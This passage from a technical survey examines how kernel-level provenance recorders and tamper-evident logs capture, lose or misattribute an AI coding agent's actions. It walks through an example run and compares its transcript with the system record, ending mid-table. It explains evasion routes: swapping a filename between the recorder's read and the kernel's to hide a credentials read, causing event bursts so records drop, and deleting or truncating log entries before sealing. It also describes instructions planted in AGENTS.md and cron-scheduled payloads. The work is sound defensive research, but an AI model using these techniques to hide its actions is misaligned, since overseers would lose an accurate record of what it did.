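Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, examined the kernel's code for movements of information that a recorder could miss. Their program runs inside the compiler and represents each system call as a graph, where each path is one way the call could execute. It traces these paths backwards from each instruction that moves information. If it reaches a hook, the recorder has a chance to capture that movement. If it reaches the start of the call first, the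 recorder may miss it.

Many of these apparent gaps are harmless because no real execution could follow the paths involved. For example, a path might require the same variable to be zero at one step and greater than ten at the next. The program collects each path's conditions and uses an automated solver to check whether they can all be true. Mediation is complete for a system call if no possible path moves information without passing a hook.

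Of the 38 system calls in the published results, 31 passed:

| Kind of system call | Passed | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 10 of 10 | None |
| Starting processes and programs | 5 of 5 | None |
| Sharing or transferring memory | 8 of 8 | None that the researchers counted as a real flow |
| Sending and receiving network data | 6 of 8 | One possible path each in `sendmmsg` and `recvmmsg`, which handle several messages at once |
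| Message queues | 2 of 4 | No hook in the two POSIX calls, `mq_timedsend` and `mq_timedreceive` |
| Moving data through pipes with `splice`, `tee` and `vmsplice` | 0 of 3 | No hook in `tee` or for pipe-to-pipe `splice`, and one possible path in `vmsplice` |

The results are reassuring about ordinary scripts, which mostly use the calls for reading, writing and starting programs. They also show that LPM's argument does not hold for information flow in general, because a hook placed after each LSM hook cannot record a path that has no LSM hook. The analysis may itself be incomplete, because the researchers had to identify the instructions that move information partly by rules of thumb. If they missed one, the program would not have checked the paths leading to it.

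Georget and colleagues proposed new hooks, and CamFlow's developers turned the proposals into a kernel patch. In *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018) say the patch gives CamFlow stronger guarantees than earlier recorders had. They also built a tool that works out which hooks each system call reaches and what graph those hooks should produce, but a person still has to check the results.

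Some of the repairs had still not reached the standard kernel by November 2021, when CamFlow (2021) released the patch separately for Linux 5.15.4. Houssel and colleagues report that the original gaps, found in Linux 4.3, involved pipes, `splice`, repeated socket messages, and the calls that end memory mappings and shared memory. They say the kernel now includes some of the missing hooks but do not identify which. An operator who needs one of these paths covered has to check the kernel version in use.

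Placing a hook on every path does not guarantee a complete record. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (2017) shows that a tracker can detect each movement of data and still miss an indirect flow when several movements overlap in time. Recorders can also lose events after a hook has captured them.

Recorders that use system calls have less evidence of completeness. Linux 6.14 has 407 system calls, and each recorder's developers choose which to record. eAudit records 81. The system described in *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) went from 47 to 66 over four years. The additions suggest that the original selection left out something useful, and 66 may not be enough either. Houssel and colleagues surveyed provenance systems and found none whose developers had verified that the chosen events were sufficient. CamFlow probably comes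 closest, because its patch is based on an analysis of the kernel's code.

### What kernel records leave out

Hooks cannot capture some information, wherever developers place them. The largest category is computation inside a process, which both Hi-Fi and PASS treat as a black box.

This makes it hard to tell which part of a program is responsible for an action. In event 3, the kernel would record that the Python process read the credentials file, but not which library caused the read. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that records the chain of library calls behind each system call, which adds 7% to running time on average. The system identified attacks, made through malicious or vulnerable libraries, that recorders based only on system calls could not.

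Memory-mapped files are another gap. A program can map a file into its memory with a system call, then read or change the file without further system calls. Two processes can share memory in the same way. Hi-Fi records when the mapping begins and whether it allows reading, writing or both, but not the individual reads and writes. A recorder can treat information as flowing for as long as the mapping exists, which avoids missing a flow but also records some that never happened.

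Asynchronous I/O is mainly a problem for recorders that watch system calls. With Linux's `io_uring` interface, a program puts requests in memory shared with the kernel, which can carry out many of them without separate system calls. A recorder that watches only `read` and `write` calls would miss these file operations. An LSM hook can still capture those that pass through the same security check as ordinary reads and writes, which is one reason to record at the check instead of at the start of the system call.

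Encryption hides the contents of network traffic from the kernel. When `build.py` contacts the remote service in event 5, a library inside the process normally encrypts the request before the kernel receives it. The kernel can still record the address, the port, the time and the amount of data. CamFlow can also save the contents of packets, but here they would be unreadable. A uprobe, a variant of the kprobe, can attach to a function inside a program, so it could read the request before encryption. But somebody has to know which function to attach it to, and a program that the agent has just written may not use that function.

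The reason for an action is usually missing too. The kernel may handle the text that would explain it, but only as encrypted traffic or unlabelled data in a file. CamFlow partly remedies this by letting a program write log messages to a special file and attaching each message to the process that wrote it. An agent's harness could use this to add tool calls and approvals to the provenance graph, although those entries would be only as reliable as the harness.

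### The eight events in a kernel record

Suppose that a recorder covers the whole machine, that it loses no events, and that `build.py` uses ordinary file and network operations. The example run would then appear as follows:

| Event | What the kernel record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent calls the shell tool | Encrypted traffic between the harness and the model's provider | The tool call itself |
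| 2. Python process starts | The program, its arguments, its user and its parent process | Why the agent started it |
| 3. Library reads credentials | A read of the file by the Python process | Which library was responsible |
| 4. Script writes `summary.csv` | A write to the file by the Python process | How the script produced the contents |
| 5. Script sends a request | The remote address, the time and the amount of data | The contents of the request |
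| 6. Service changes a record | Nothing, because it happens on another machine | The whole event |
| 7. Scheduled job reads the file | A read of `summary.csv` by a different process | What the job did with the data |
| 8. Agent reports that it is done | More encrypted traffic, and perhaps a write to the session file | The text of the message and its meaning |

The kernel record directly contains events 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. A full transcript of the same run would contain the other two events on this machine, the tool call and the final message. An investigator with both records would have some direct evidence of seven events, but would still need to show that the `build.py` in the tool call was the Python process in the kernel record. The investigator would need a record from the remote service for event 6.

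## How captured events are lost or altered

After a hook captures an event, a kernel recorder briefly holds it in memory before writing it to disk. During that time, the event can be dropped because the buffer is full, or an attacker can delete it. Other events are recorded incorrectly because an argument's value changes between the recorder's read and the kernel's.

### From the hook to the disk

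Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, describe a Linux recorder that stores raw system calls. On its way to the disk, a call goes through these steps:

1. An eBPF program at the start or end of the call packs the details into a record, which averaged 17 bytes in one test.
2. The program puts the record in a small cache that belongs to one processor core.
3. When the cache holds about 100 records, the program copies them to a 16-megabyte ring buffer that all the cores share.
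4. A logging program outside the kernel reads the ring buffer and writes the records to a file.

If records arrive faster than the logging program can remove them, the ring buffer fills and the recorder drops new records. A larger buffer helps only with short bursts, because a steady surplus will eventually fill a buffer of any size.

eAudit avoids most losses by handling records in batches. On a 12-core test machine, adding a message to the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the logging program took about 2.9. A recorder that did both for every call would need 3.7 microseconds each time, so it could handle at most about 270,000 calls a second. Busy programs on several cores can make millions. eAudit adds one message per 100 calls and wakes the logging program once per 800, which brings the cost per call down to

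```
0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds
```

At that speed, eAudit could in principle handle tens of millions of system calls a second. In the developers' hardest test, a program made about 17 million calls a second and eAudit lost none of them. Without the batching and tuning, it lost more than half of the events in many of the multi-core tests.

A record that reaches the disk can still lack detail. eAudit stores at most 32 of a program's command-line arguments, and it omits the data that programs read and write. If an agent passes 50 file names to a command, some of the names will be missing from the record.

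### How much the recorders lose

A log does not usually reveal how many events are missing from it, so Houssel and colleagues generated a known number. They ran three workloads, each designed to produce 50,000 events of one kind: connections to a web server, new files of 512 kilobytes, or runs of the `echo` command. Each recorder ran in its own virtual machine with its default settings. The researchers counted the matching events in its output and calculated

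```
log loss = (1 − events recorded / events expected) × 100%
```

A recorder that stored 2,000 of the 50,000 events would have a log loss of 96%.

The four systems that build provenance graphs (CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE) lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. CamFlow lost none in the process workload but 95 to 96% in the other two. eAudit lost no events in any workload, and it added only 12% to processor time in the file workload, compared with 45% for CamFlow. However, eAudit does not build a graph, so other software would have to assemble one from its output, which was a stream of 4.1 million edges for the process workload.

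A graph's size does not reliably indicate how complete it is. CamFlow creates a node for every packet, so its graph of the network workload had 300,000 nodes even though about 95% of the events were missing.

The formula also counts an event as lost whether a buffer overflowed or the recorder never captured it. The researchers counted only one kind of event in each workload, so a recorder might do better or worse with other kinds.

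Event loss varies a lot with the machine and the settings. Sekar and colleagues also tested CamFlow with repeated `echo` commands, but on a two-core machine, and it lost events until they slowed the commands down by a factor of eight. In their file test, it lost about 66% of events at full speed, and they had to slow the test down by a factor of 16 to stop the losses. Linux's built-in audit system lost nothing in either test, but only because it slowed the programs down by factors of five and eight. SPADE, which relies on the same audit system, lost 91 to 99% of events in the tests by Houssel and colleagues.

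Even eAudit lost up to 4.94% of the data in stress tests that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. They ran seven tests with 16 threads each on a 36-core virtual machine. eAudit lost nothing in the test that compiled the Linux kernel.

None of these tests involved an AI agent, whose workload is much less steady. An agent often waits several seconds for the model to respond, which gives a recorder time to empty its buffers. The tests with added delays suggest that few events would be lost during these waits. So a 96% loss in a burst test does not mean that CamFlow would miss 96% of an agent's actions over several hours.

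However, a single tool call that unpacks an archive or runs a large test suite can cause its own burst of many thousands of events. If `build.py` reads the credentials file during the burst, the recorder may drop the record of that read, even though the average loss over the whole run could still be low. The application trace may not show the read either, because it may contain only one entry for the entire command.

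In tests by Sekar and colleagues, the monitoring tool Sysdig lost over 95% of events in its worst test but captured nearly everything during compilation of the Linux kernel, which makes relatively few system calls. The tools Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share even during compilation, which is probably the closest of the tests to a coding agent's work. Sekar and colleagues also warn that an attacker can deliberately create a burst of events and act while the recorder is dropping some of them.

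### When the recorder and the kernel read different arguments

When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel an address in its own memory where it has stored the file's name. A recorder that runs at the start of the system call reads the name from that address, and the kernel reads it again a moment later. Between the two reads, another thread of the same program can change the name.

If `build.py` were written to hide event 3, the read of the credentials file, it could start by requesting to open `notes.txt`. It could then replace that name with the credentials file's path after the recorder had read the name but before the kernel did. The log would show a read of `notes.txt`, but the kernel would have opened the credentials file. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. An ordinary script is unlikely to do this by accident, so it matters mainly when the agent,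 or whoever supplied its code, is trying to avoid detection.

According to Houssel and colleagues, 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) take at least one memory address from the program. Of these, 96 use it to pass a file name or file handle, and eight use it to pass a network address. These calls are enough to conceal the main steps of an attack. Most of the others use the memory address to pass data or options that security tools rarely record.

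Security-module hooks, which CamFlow uses, are more resistant to this race. By the time the kernel reaches a hook, it has copied the arguments into its own memory, so the recorder reads the same copy that the kernel will use. eAudit attaches to system calls instead, partly because Ubuntu and some other Linux distributions do not enable eBPF programs at security hooks by default. An eAudit log can therefore contain every call but have the wrong file name in one of them. No recorder in the benchmark both had the protection of security hooks and lost no events in all three workloads.

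### Sealing a log

Once an entry is on disk, the remaining danger is that somebody changes or deletes it. The three-entry log below uses a hash chain, which Nian and colleagues place at level 2 of their integrity scale. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same value. The values in the log are invented and much shorter than real ones.

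| Entry | Event | Stored hash | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python starts `build.py` | `4a` | Entry 1 |
| 2 | Python reads the credentials file | `c7` | `4a` and entry 2 |
| 3 | Python contacts the remote service | `1e` | `c7` and entry 3 |

Suppose an attacker wants to change the file recorded in entry 2 from the credentials file to `notes.txt`. Append-only storage would block the edit. But if the attacker edited a copy of the log on its way to an auditor, nothing in the entries would reveal the change.

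With the hash chain, an auditor who recalculates the hash of the edited entry might get `90` instead of `c7` and would know something was wrong. A careful attacker would therefore store `90` and also recalculate the hash of entry 3. The chain would then be consistent again, and the auditor could detect the edit only by comparing the last hash with a copy of `1e` kept elsewhere.

A digital signature on the last hash solves this problem as long as the attacker does not have the signing key, but it does not automatically prevent truncation. If the recorder signs the hash after every entry, the attacker can delete the third of three entries and present the first two with the valid signature made after the second. The auditor needs other evidence that a third entry existed.

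None of these protections can reveal an event that the recorder dropped before sealing it, or text that an agent falsified before anyone signed its transcript.

### The time before an entry is sealed

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that log entries wait in the operating system's memory for up to a few hundred milliseconds before they are secured. An attacker who gains root access, meaning full control of the machine, can delete the evidence of the break-in during that wait. Designers of secure logs had previously treated an event as safe from the moment it occurred.

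The KennyLoggings system calculates a tag for each log entry inside the kernel as the event happens. A tag is a short code that nobody can produce without a secret key. The system uses a new key for every entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who takes control after entry 3 cannot make a valid tag for a false version of entry 2. The auditor has the secret from which all the keys derive and can regenerate them to check the log. Unlike with a signature, outsiders need this secret to check a tag.

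Later systems changed how the tags are combined and stored. Nitro, the recorder that Zhao and colleagues developed, keeps a running tag for each processor core:

```
new tag = old tag XOR code(key for this entry, this entry)
```

XOR combines two strings of bits, so an edit to any entry changes the final result. Nitro also saves an encrypted copy of the running tag from time to time. If the final check fails, the auditor can use these copies to find how much of the earlier log is still intact. KennyLoggings stores its tags in readable form, so an attacker can delete the latest entries and restore the tag from before they existed. Nitro's encryption prevents this truncation attack.

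Adding tags to an existing recorder can make it lose far more events. Zhao and colleagues compared two recorders designed with tags, QuickLog2 and Nitro, with eAudit and a version of eAudit to which they had added tags:

| Recorder | Tags | Loss while compiling the kernel | Loss in a tight loop of reads and writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.92% | 98.03% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 9.75% | 52.11% |
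| eAudit | No | 0% | 4.94% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% | 2.17% |

Nitro's results are good evidence that tags need not cause heavy losses if developers design the whole recorder around them. Most earlier systems were not designed this way. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that recent protected audit systems logged so inefficiently that they produced no entries for the vast majority of attack events.

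Lost entries can also make the surviving ones impossible to verify. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 move to the next key after each entry, without storing the entry's position. If a full buffer drops entry 2 after the recorder has tagged it, the auditor will check entry 3 with the key for entry 2, and that check and every later one will fail.

Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* solves this with WinSeal, an extension of eAudit. WinSeal gives every entry a sequence number and chooses the key by that number, so if entry 2 is missing, the auditor can see the gap and still verify entry 3. The auditor cannot tell from the gap whether an attacker deleted the entry or the recorder dropped it. The paper leaves the operator to decide whether to treat a gap as a sign of an attack.

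They also measured how long entries stay exposed before reaching the log. Of 15 recent exploits that give an ordinary user root access, the three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger. Under heavy load, entries in Sysdig and the Linux audit system took between one and ten seconds to reach the log. Entries in eAudit took about a tenth of a second, which is still several times longer than those three exploits took.

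When the machine was nearly idle, eAudit's average delay rose to almost ten seconds, and in some cases it approached 100 seconds. Each core empties only its own cache, and only when a program makes a system call on that core, so an idle core's last few records stay in memory. A machine running an agent may often be nearly idle while the agent waits for the model. These quiet periods make log loss less likely, but they can also give an attacker more time to delete captured records.

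WinSeal lets active cores empty the caches of idle ones, and a small background program prompts the active cores to do this when the machine is quiet. It sends the records to a remote server that accepts new entries but does not allow changes. The typical delay fell to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10 milliseconds. The fastest exploit took 8 milliseconds, so the margin is thin. In tests with many system calls, programs took 9.5% longer to run, or 15% longer with tags as well.

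The remote copy matters because tags do not prevent an attacker from deleting log entries. An auditor who finds an invalid tag knows that somebody tampered with the log, but not which files the attacker opened, and may have to assume that the whole machine is compromised. During a network failure, new entries accumulate on the local machine, where an attacker can delete them before the connection returns.

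Tags slow a machine more when it is busy. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made single-core workloads run 6 to 10 times slower on average, although their developers had reported slowdowns of around 10%. Mishra and Sekar got similarly low figures with the developers' lighter workloads, one of which produced only about 4,000 events a second. An agent that spends most of its time waiting may be closer to these lighter workloads, except during large builds and tests.

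### Recovering authorship from the text

If the logs are gone, the agents' written output may be the only evidence left. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, a method for working out which of several agents wrote each part of that output.

Under this method, each agent has a secret key. The agent's software slightly shifts the odds of each token (a word or piece of a word) that its language model could write next, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. An auditor who has all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key, then looks for the points where the best-matching key changes from one agent's to another's.

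In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Existing watermarking schemes adapted for the same task scored between 74.4% and 84.2%. Two ordinary language models given only the text scored below 33%.

A harder test was to identify the agent responsible for a failure after the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcript. Accuracy was 21.51 to 24.45% with the method and 0 to 4.17% without it. Even with the names left in, accuracy was only 33 to 54%, so judging which agent was at fault accounts for much of the difficulty.

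The method works only if every agent's software applies its key as the agent writes. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test agents that try to remove or forge it. The method attributes text but cannot recover actions. In the example run, it might help identify which agent wrote the final message, and possibly which wrote `build.py`, although the attribution tests used conversations, not code. It cannot help with the read of the credentials file, which produced no text.

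## Tracing cause and effect through processes and files

Even a kernel record with no lost events becomes provenance only when someone links each event to its cause. On a busy machine, an investigator would have to separate events 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 of the example run from thousands of others produced by browsers, backup programs and other agents. The entry for a file read identifies a process, but not the agent behind it.

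### Following the process tree

The simplest way to link events to the agent is through parent processes. When one process starts another, the kernel stores which was the parent, so a recorder can begin at the agent's harness and attribute everything its descendants do to the agent. This covers events 2 to 5, because the harness started the Python process.

The method works well when each agent session has its own container. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, attached a `ptrace`-based recorder to the first process in each container and followed all its descendants. No process outside a container can descend from one inside it, and each recorder wrote its own log. In ten trials with three sessions running at once, none of the 8,240 logged events carried another session's tag. The test did not check whether each log contained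 all of its own session's events. King and colleagues also exclude agents that run without a wrapper on a shared machine, agents that started before the recorder did, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications, so they probably leave out many coding agents.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a sub-agent may share a process with its parent agent. The two then occupy the same place in the process tree and cannot be separated by process.

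The tree also loses a link when a program starts a child process and exits immediately, because the kernel then gives the child a new parent, often the service manager `systemd`. A recorder that logged the child's start can still trace it to the original program, but a tool that reads the tree later shows only the new parent.

The chain of cause and effect breaks more seriously when it passes through a file. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to write a script, `payload.sh`, and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later `cron`, the system's job scheduler, starts a shell, which runs the script and connects to the attacker. The shell descends from `cron` and not from the agent, which may have exited long before. Even a perfect process tree would not connect the shell to the agent, and a tool such as AgentSight, which watches only the agent's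 own tree, would miss the shell. Event 7 is a harmless example of the same problem, in which `summary.csv` is the only link between the agent and the scheduled job.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe an eBPF recorder designed to follow links through files. It puts a marker on the agent's process and spreads the marker by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the marker of the process that started it, and keeps it when it loads a different program.
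2. When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
3. When an unmarked process reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

*Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* already described the third rule in 2006 as a way to connect an attacker's separate login sessions, and warned that it produces false dependencies.

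The fourth rule is stranger because it carries influence from child to parent, when influence normally flows the other way. Agent-Warden does not track pipes, so the rule helps when a short-lived child reads something and passes the result back to its parent through one. Cui and colleagues call the rule conservative, meaning that it deliberately errs towards too many links, since the parent may never have used what the child produced.

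Agent-Warden attaches a file's marker to its inode, so renaming the file does not remove the marker. Agent-Warden's code runs after each file operation and ignores failed operations, whereas CamFlow's hooks run before the kernel carries out the operation.

One way to store the markers is in a table indexed by process number. This works on older kernels, but old entries must be removed carefully because Linux reuses process numbers. The other way is to attach each marker to the kernel's own data structure for the process or file, so the kernel deletes the marker along with the structure.

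### Three updates by hand

Cui and colleagues express the rules as one equation. Let τ be a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every process or file that has the marker. Each event has a matrix C containing a single one. Its row is the source of the influence and its column is the destination. After the event, the new row is

```
τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))
```

The symbol ⊗ means matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, and ∨ means OR applied to each entry. An entry is therefore 1 after the event if it was already 1 or if the event connects it to a marked source.

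Four entries are enough for events 2, 4 and 7. In order, they are the harness, the Python process, `summary.csv` and the scheduled job. Only the harness has a marker at the start, so τ is (1 0 0 0). In event 2, the harness starts Python, which puts the one in row 1, column 2:

```
              | 0 1 0 0 |
(1 0 0 0)  ⊗  | 0 0 0 0 |  =  (0 1 0 0)
              | 0 0 0 0 |
              | 0 0 0 0 |

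(1 0 0 0)  ∨  (0 1 0 0)    =  (1 1 0 0)
```

The other two events work the same way:

| Event | Position of the one in C | τ before | τ ⊗ C | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Harness starts Python | Row 1, column 2 | (1 0 0 0) | (0 1 0 0) | (1 1 0 0) |
| 4. Python writes `summary.csv` | Row 2, column 3 | (1 1 0 0) | (0 0 1 0) | (1 1 1 0) |
| 7. Job reads `summary.csv` | Row 3, column 4 | (1 1 1 0) | (0 0 0 1) | (1 1 1 1) |

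In event 7 the job reads the file, but the influence runs from the file to the job, so the file supplies the row. The job ends up with the agent's marker even though the two processes are not related by ancestry.

The result depends on the order of events. If the job had read the old `summary.csv` before the script wrote to it, τ would have been (1 1 0 0) at the time of the read. The product would have been all zeros, and the job would correctly have stayed unmarked.

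A missing event can have the same effect on a real link. *SherAgent* (2026) gives missing log data as one reason investigation tools fail, because they rely on unbroken chains of events. Agent-Warden should cope better with an overflowing buffer, because it updates the markers inside the kernel and sends the graph's edges out separately. Losing the edge for event 4 would not remove the marker from `summary.csv`, so the job would still become marked, although the graph would not show how.

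Event 3, the read of the credentials file, doesn't change τ, because the file is unmarked and the Python process already has its marker. A marked `summary.csv` is therefore evidence that the agent influenced the file, but not that the file contains credentials. To find out whether it does, an investigator would need another marker that starts from the credentials file. Event 5 doesn't change τ either, because the model has entries only for processes and files.

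Because τ has a single bit per entry, it also cannot distinguish two monitored agents, although the edges in the graph may. An older system, *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016), instead keeps a set of sources for each item. In the paper's example, a browser receives data from `socket0` and writes a file. The browser's set becomes {`socket0`}, and the file gets the same set. An investigator can then read the file's possible origins from its set.

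### One scenario, 120 runs

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a scenario where the expected links were known in advance. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent then started `cat`, which read the renamed file. The researchers ran this 30 times with each storage method on both an x86-64 machine and an ARM64 machine, and inspected every graph by hand. All 120 graphs contained every expected link.

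They also recorded the workload with Langfuse. Its trace contained the agent's instrumented steps but none of the monitoring script's actions, so it followed the chain of cause and effect only as far as the file. Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass on a shared trace identifier, but nobody had instrumented the monitoring script, and an ordinary file does not pass on an identifier by itself. Cui and colleagues therefore do not present the gap as a defect in Langfuse.

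All 120 runs repeat one chain, so the perfect score is good evidence that the code applies its rules reliably on both machines, but it doesn't measure how often Agent-Warden misses links that nobody planned. If the researchers had drawn 120 different chains at random from real agent work, finding them all would suggest a miss rate below about 2.5%, but repeating one chain sets no such limit. A better test would need a complete list of the true links from some other source, which is hard to get when an agent chooses its own steps.

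The running-time figures come from a separate synthetic workload, which repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On the x86-64 machine, Agent-Warden added 0.2% to running time with the table and 1.1% with the attached markers. On the ARM64 machine, it added 3.5% with either. The x86-64 figures varied between rounds by more than their own size, so they show little more than that the increase was small.

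Long delays are a more serious problem, because much of the reason for tracking files is to catch delayed reads. A file's marker lasts only while the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. The kernel can drop the inode when memory runs short, and a restart also removes the markers. In the recorded workload, an independent polling service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden linked the attempt to the agent. If the scheduled job in event 7 runs overnight, the delay could be hours. By then `summary.csv` may have lost its marker, and the job's read would look unrelated to the agent.

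CamQuery, an extension of CamFlow built by Pasquier and colleagues, avoids this problem by storing provenance in a file's extended attributes. The file system keeps these small labelled values on disk, so they survive a restart. Cui and colleagues suggest extended attributes as a future improvement and expect them to add some overhead. Agent-Warden also misses memory-mapped files, `io_uring` operations and anything that passes through a socket.

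### When the marker spreads too far

Tracing can miss a link and leave out something the agent did, or it can draw a false link and attribute to the agent something it didn't do. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted unknown, because it can blame one agent for another's actions.

Agent-Warden's rules could produce many false links. Suppose the scheduled job in event 7 finishes and its parent is `cron`. Rule 4 marks `cron`. As written, rule 1 then marks every job `cron` starts afterward, and rule 2 marks every file those jobs write. Within a day the marker could reach backups and maintenance jobs that never touched `summary.csv`. The equation would never remove the marker, because OR can turn a zero into a one but not the reverse.

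Cui and colleagues acknowledge that rule 4 can create false links, and that if a process has lost its original parent, the rule may mark `systemd` instead. That could be worse than marking `cron`, since `systemd` starts most background services on many Linux machines. They did not measure how often either problem occurs. Dropping the rule would stop this spread, but would also lose results that a child did pass back to its parent.

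Long-running programs make tracing difficult even without rule 4. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged attack on a user who kept a mail program and the Firefox browser open. Over 29 minutes, the user viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email linked to a malicious page, from which Firefox downloaded a program that opened a back door.

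An investigator tracing the system-call log backwards from the malicious program would reach Firefox and then 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. The log records every event accurately, but it treats Firefox as a single node. This causes the same false provenance as in PASS, and the false links multiply the longer a program runs. Researchers call this dependence explosion.

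Timestamps aren't enough to trace the file Firefox wrote back to the malicious page. The last connection before the write was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

The explosion can also occur when tracing forwards. In another of the staged attacks, the intruder edited `.bash_history`, a list of past commands that the `bash` shell reads when it starts. Every later shell, and every program started from it, therefore appeared to depend on the attacker. Tracing through the ordinary log linked 348 processes and 512 files to the attack, which had actually involved four processes and one file. An agent that added a line to `.bash_history` would cause the same explosion under Agent-Warden's first three rules.

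### Splitting a process into units

Lee and colleagues' remedy, called BEEP, divides a process into smaller pieces. They examined 94 long-running Linux programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found that all of them were built around loops that wait for an event and handle it. BEEP treats each pass through such a loop as a separate unit:

1. During training runs on typical tasks, BEEP finds the program's main loops and the places in memory where one pass leaves work for another.
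2. It alters the compiled program to make a special system call at the start of each pass and at each handover of work.
3. Linux's audit system logs these calls along with the ordinary ones.
4. An analysis program works backwards from a suspicious event and keeps only the units connected to it.

The handovers matter because units are not fully independent. In Firefox, one thread displays a page and another writes the downloaded file to disk. If BEEP split the process without recording the handover between them, the record would not show where the file came from.

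In the Firefox attack, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and still identified the right email. Lee and colleagues also traced back 100 files chosen at random from a day of ordinary use, and BEEP reduced the average graph from 786 edges to 67.

An altered program took less than 1.4% longer to run and produced about 12% more log data on average, although Firefox produced 37% more. Training took roughly 10 to 200 times the normal running time, and somebody has to do it for every program.

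Gaps in training can also break real links. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues applied BEEP's method to a browser without using the back button during training, and the resulting chain broke at a page where the user had repeatedly gone back. They also found that the units can be too small to be useful. The file-sharing program Transmission runs its main loop about once a second, so BEEP splits a single download across thousands of units.

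MPI replaces the training with annotations from a developer, who marks the data structures that represent a task, such as a browser tab or a download. A program then works out where tasks begin and end, and inserts the recording code. Most of the tested programs needed only two or three annotations for each way of dividing them into tasks. But the method requires the source code and someone who understands it, so it has the same weakness as other disclosed provenance.

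Later systems try to avoid altering programs. *SoK*, a survey of provenance-based auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes some that infer the units from messages a program already writes to its own log, and another that uses events in the user interface. These methods work only if the program produces suitable messages or events.

Units also reintroduce some trust problems. Inam and colleagues judge that application-level systems such as BEEP lack both complete mediation and tamper resistance. BEEP relies on the program itself to mark where each unit begins, so an attacker who controls the program could mark false boundaries.

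### Where to divide an agent's work

Many of the programs an agent starts finish within seconds. Lee and colleagues consider short-running programs unlikely to cause dependence explosion, because the whole run usually serves one purpose. BEEP therefore doesn't need to be trained on `build.py`, which would be impractical if the agent had just written it. Programs that keep running, such as browsers, database servers and the harness itself, are more difficult.

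BEEP's method suits loops whose passes mostly deal with separate requests. The harness also runs in a loop, and each tool call has a clear beginning and end where the record could be divided. But each pass includes the results of earlier ones, so a web page from the first step can influence a command in the fiftieth. Dividing the record at each tool call would remove real links along with false ones. Keeping the whole session as one unit preserves the real links, but makes every later action appear to depend on everything the agent has read.

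AgentLoupe instead divides the work by user prompt. It reads the harness's messages to the model before they are encrypted and gives each new, independent prompt its own label. The label then spreads to processes, files and sockets by rules much like Agent-Warden's. If a session reads a file with an older label and then receives a new prompt, AgentLoupe records a reference from the new label to the old one rather than merging them, so an investigator can choose whether to follow it.

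Bao and colleagues tested this on two staged attacks. In the `cron` attack, AgentLoupe connected the attacker's shell to the request that had led the agent to create the script. In the other, a malicious instruction was planted in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, during one session and carried out in a later one. AgentLoupe linked the later session to the earlier one through the file. It increased completion time by 4.5% to 8% across three ordinary tasks, including reading through a code repository and compiling a program.

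Neither attack tests how well the labels work in everyday use, where far more files pass between sessions for innocent reasons. Bao and colleagues say that dependence explosion remains a risk, and that they have not measured how many false links AgentLoupe makes or how many real ones it misses.

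## Comparing the agent's trace with the system's record

Following processes and files gives an investigator a list of what the agent's programs did on the machine. To find which of those actions are missing from the agent's own trace, the investigator has to match the two records and explain any unmatched entries. Either record can contain these, because the trace may also include actions that never happened.

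### Matching a tool call to a process

Suppose an investigator has a full transcript of the `build.py` run and a kernel record of the whole machine. The two probably use different clocks. Recorders built on eBPF commonly stamp events with the time since the machine started, while a harness uses calendar time. If the recorder reads both clocks at the same moment, the investigator can convert one kind of time to the other. For example, if 86,400 seconds after startup was 10:00:00, a process that started at 86,405.04 seconds started at 10:00:05.04. The recorder should repeat the reading now and then, because the machine may correct its calendar clock during a run.

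Here are the two records on a single timeline, with invented timestamps. In this version of the run, the script prints one line, and the agent's final message also includes a claim that the tests passed.

| Time | Transcript | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05.00 | Shell call, `python build.py` | |
| 10:00:05.04 | | Harness starts Python with the argument `build.py` |
| 10:00:05.30 | | Python reads 140 files from its standard library |
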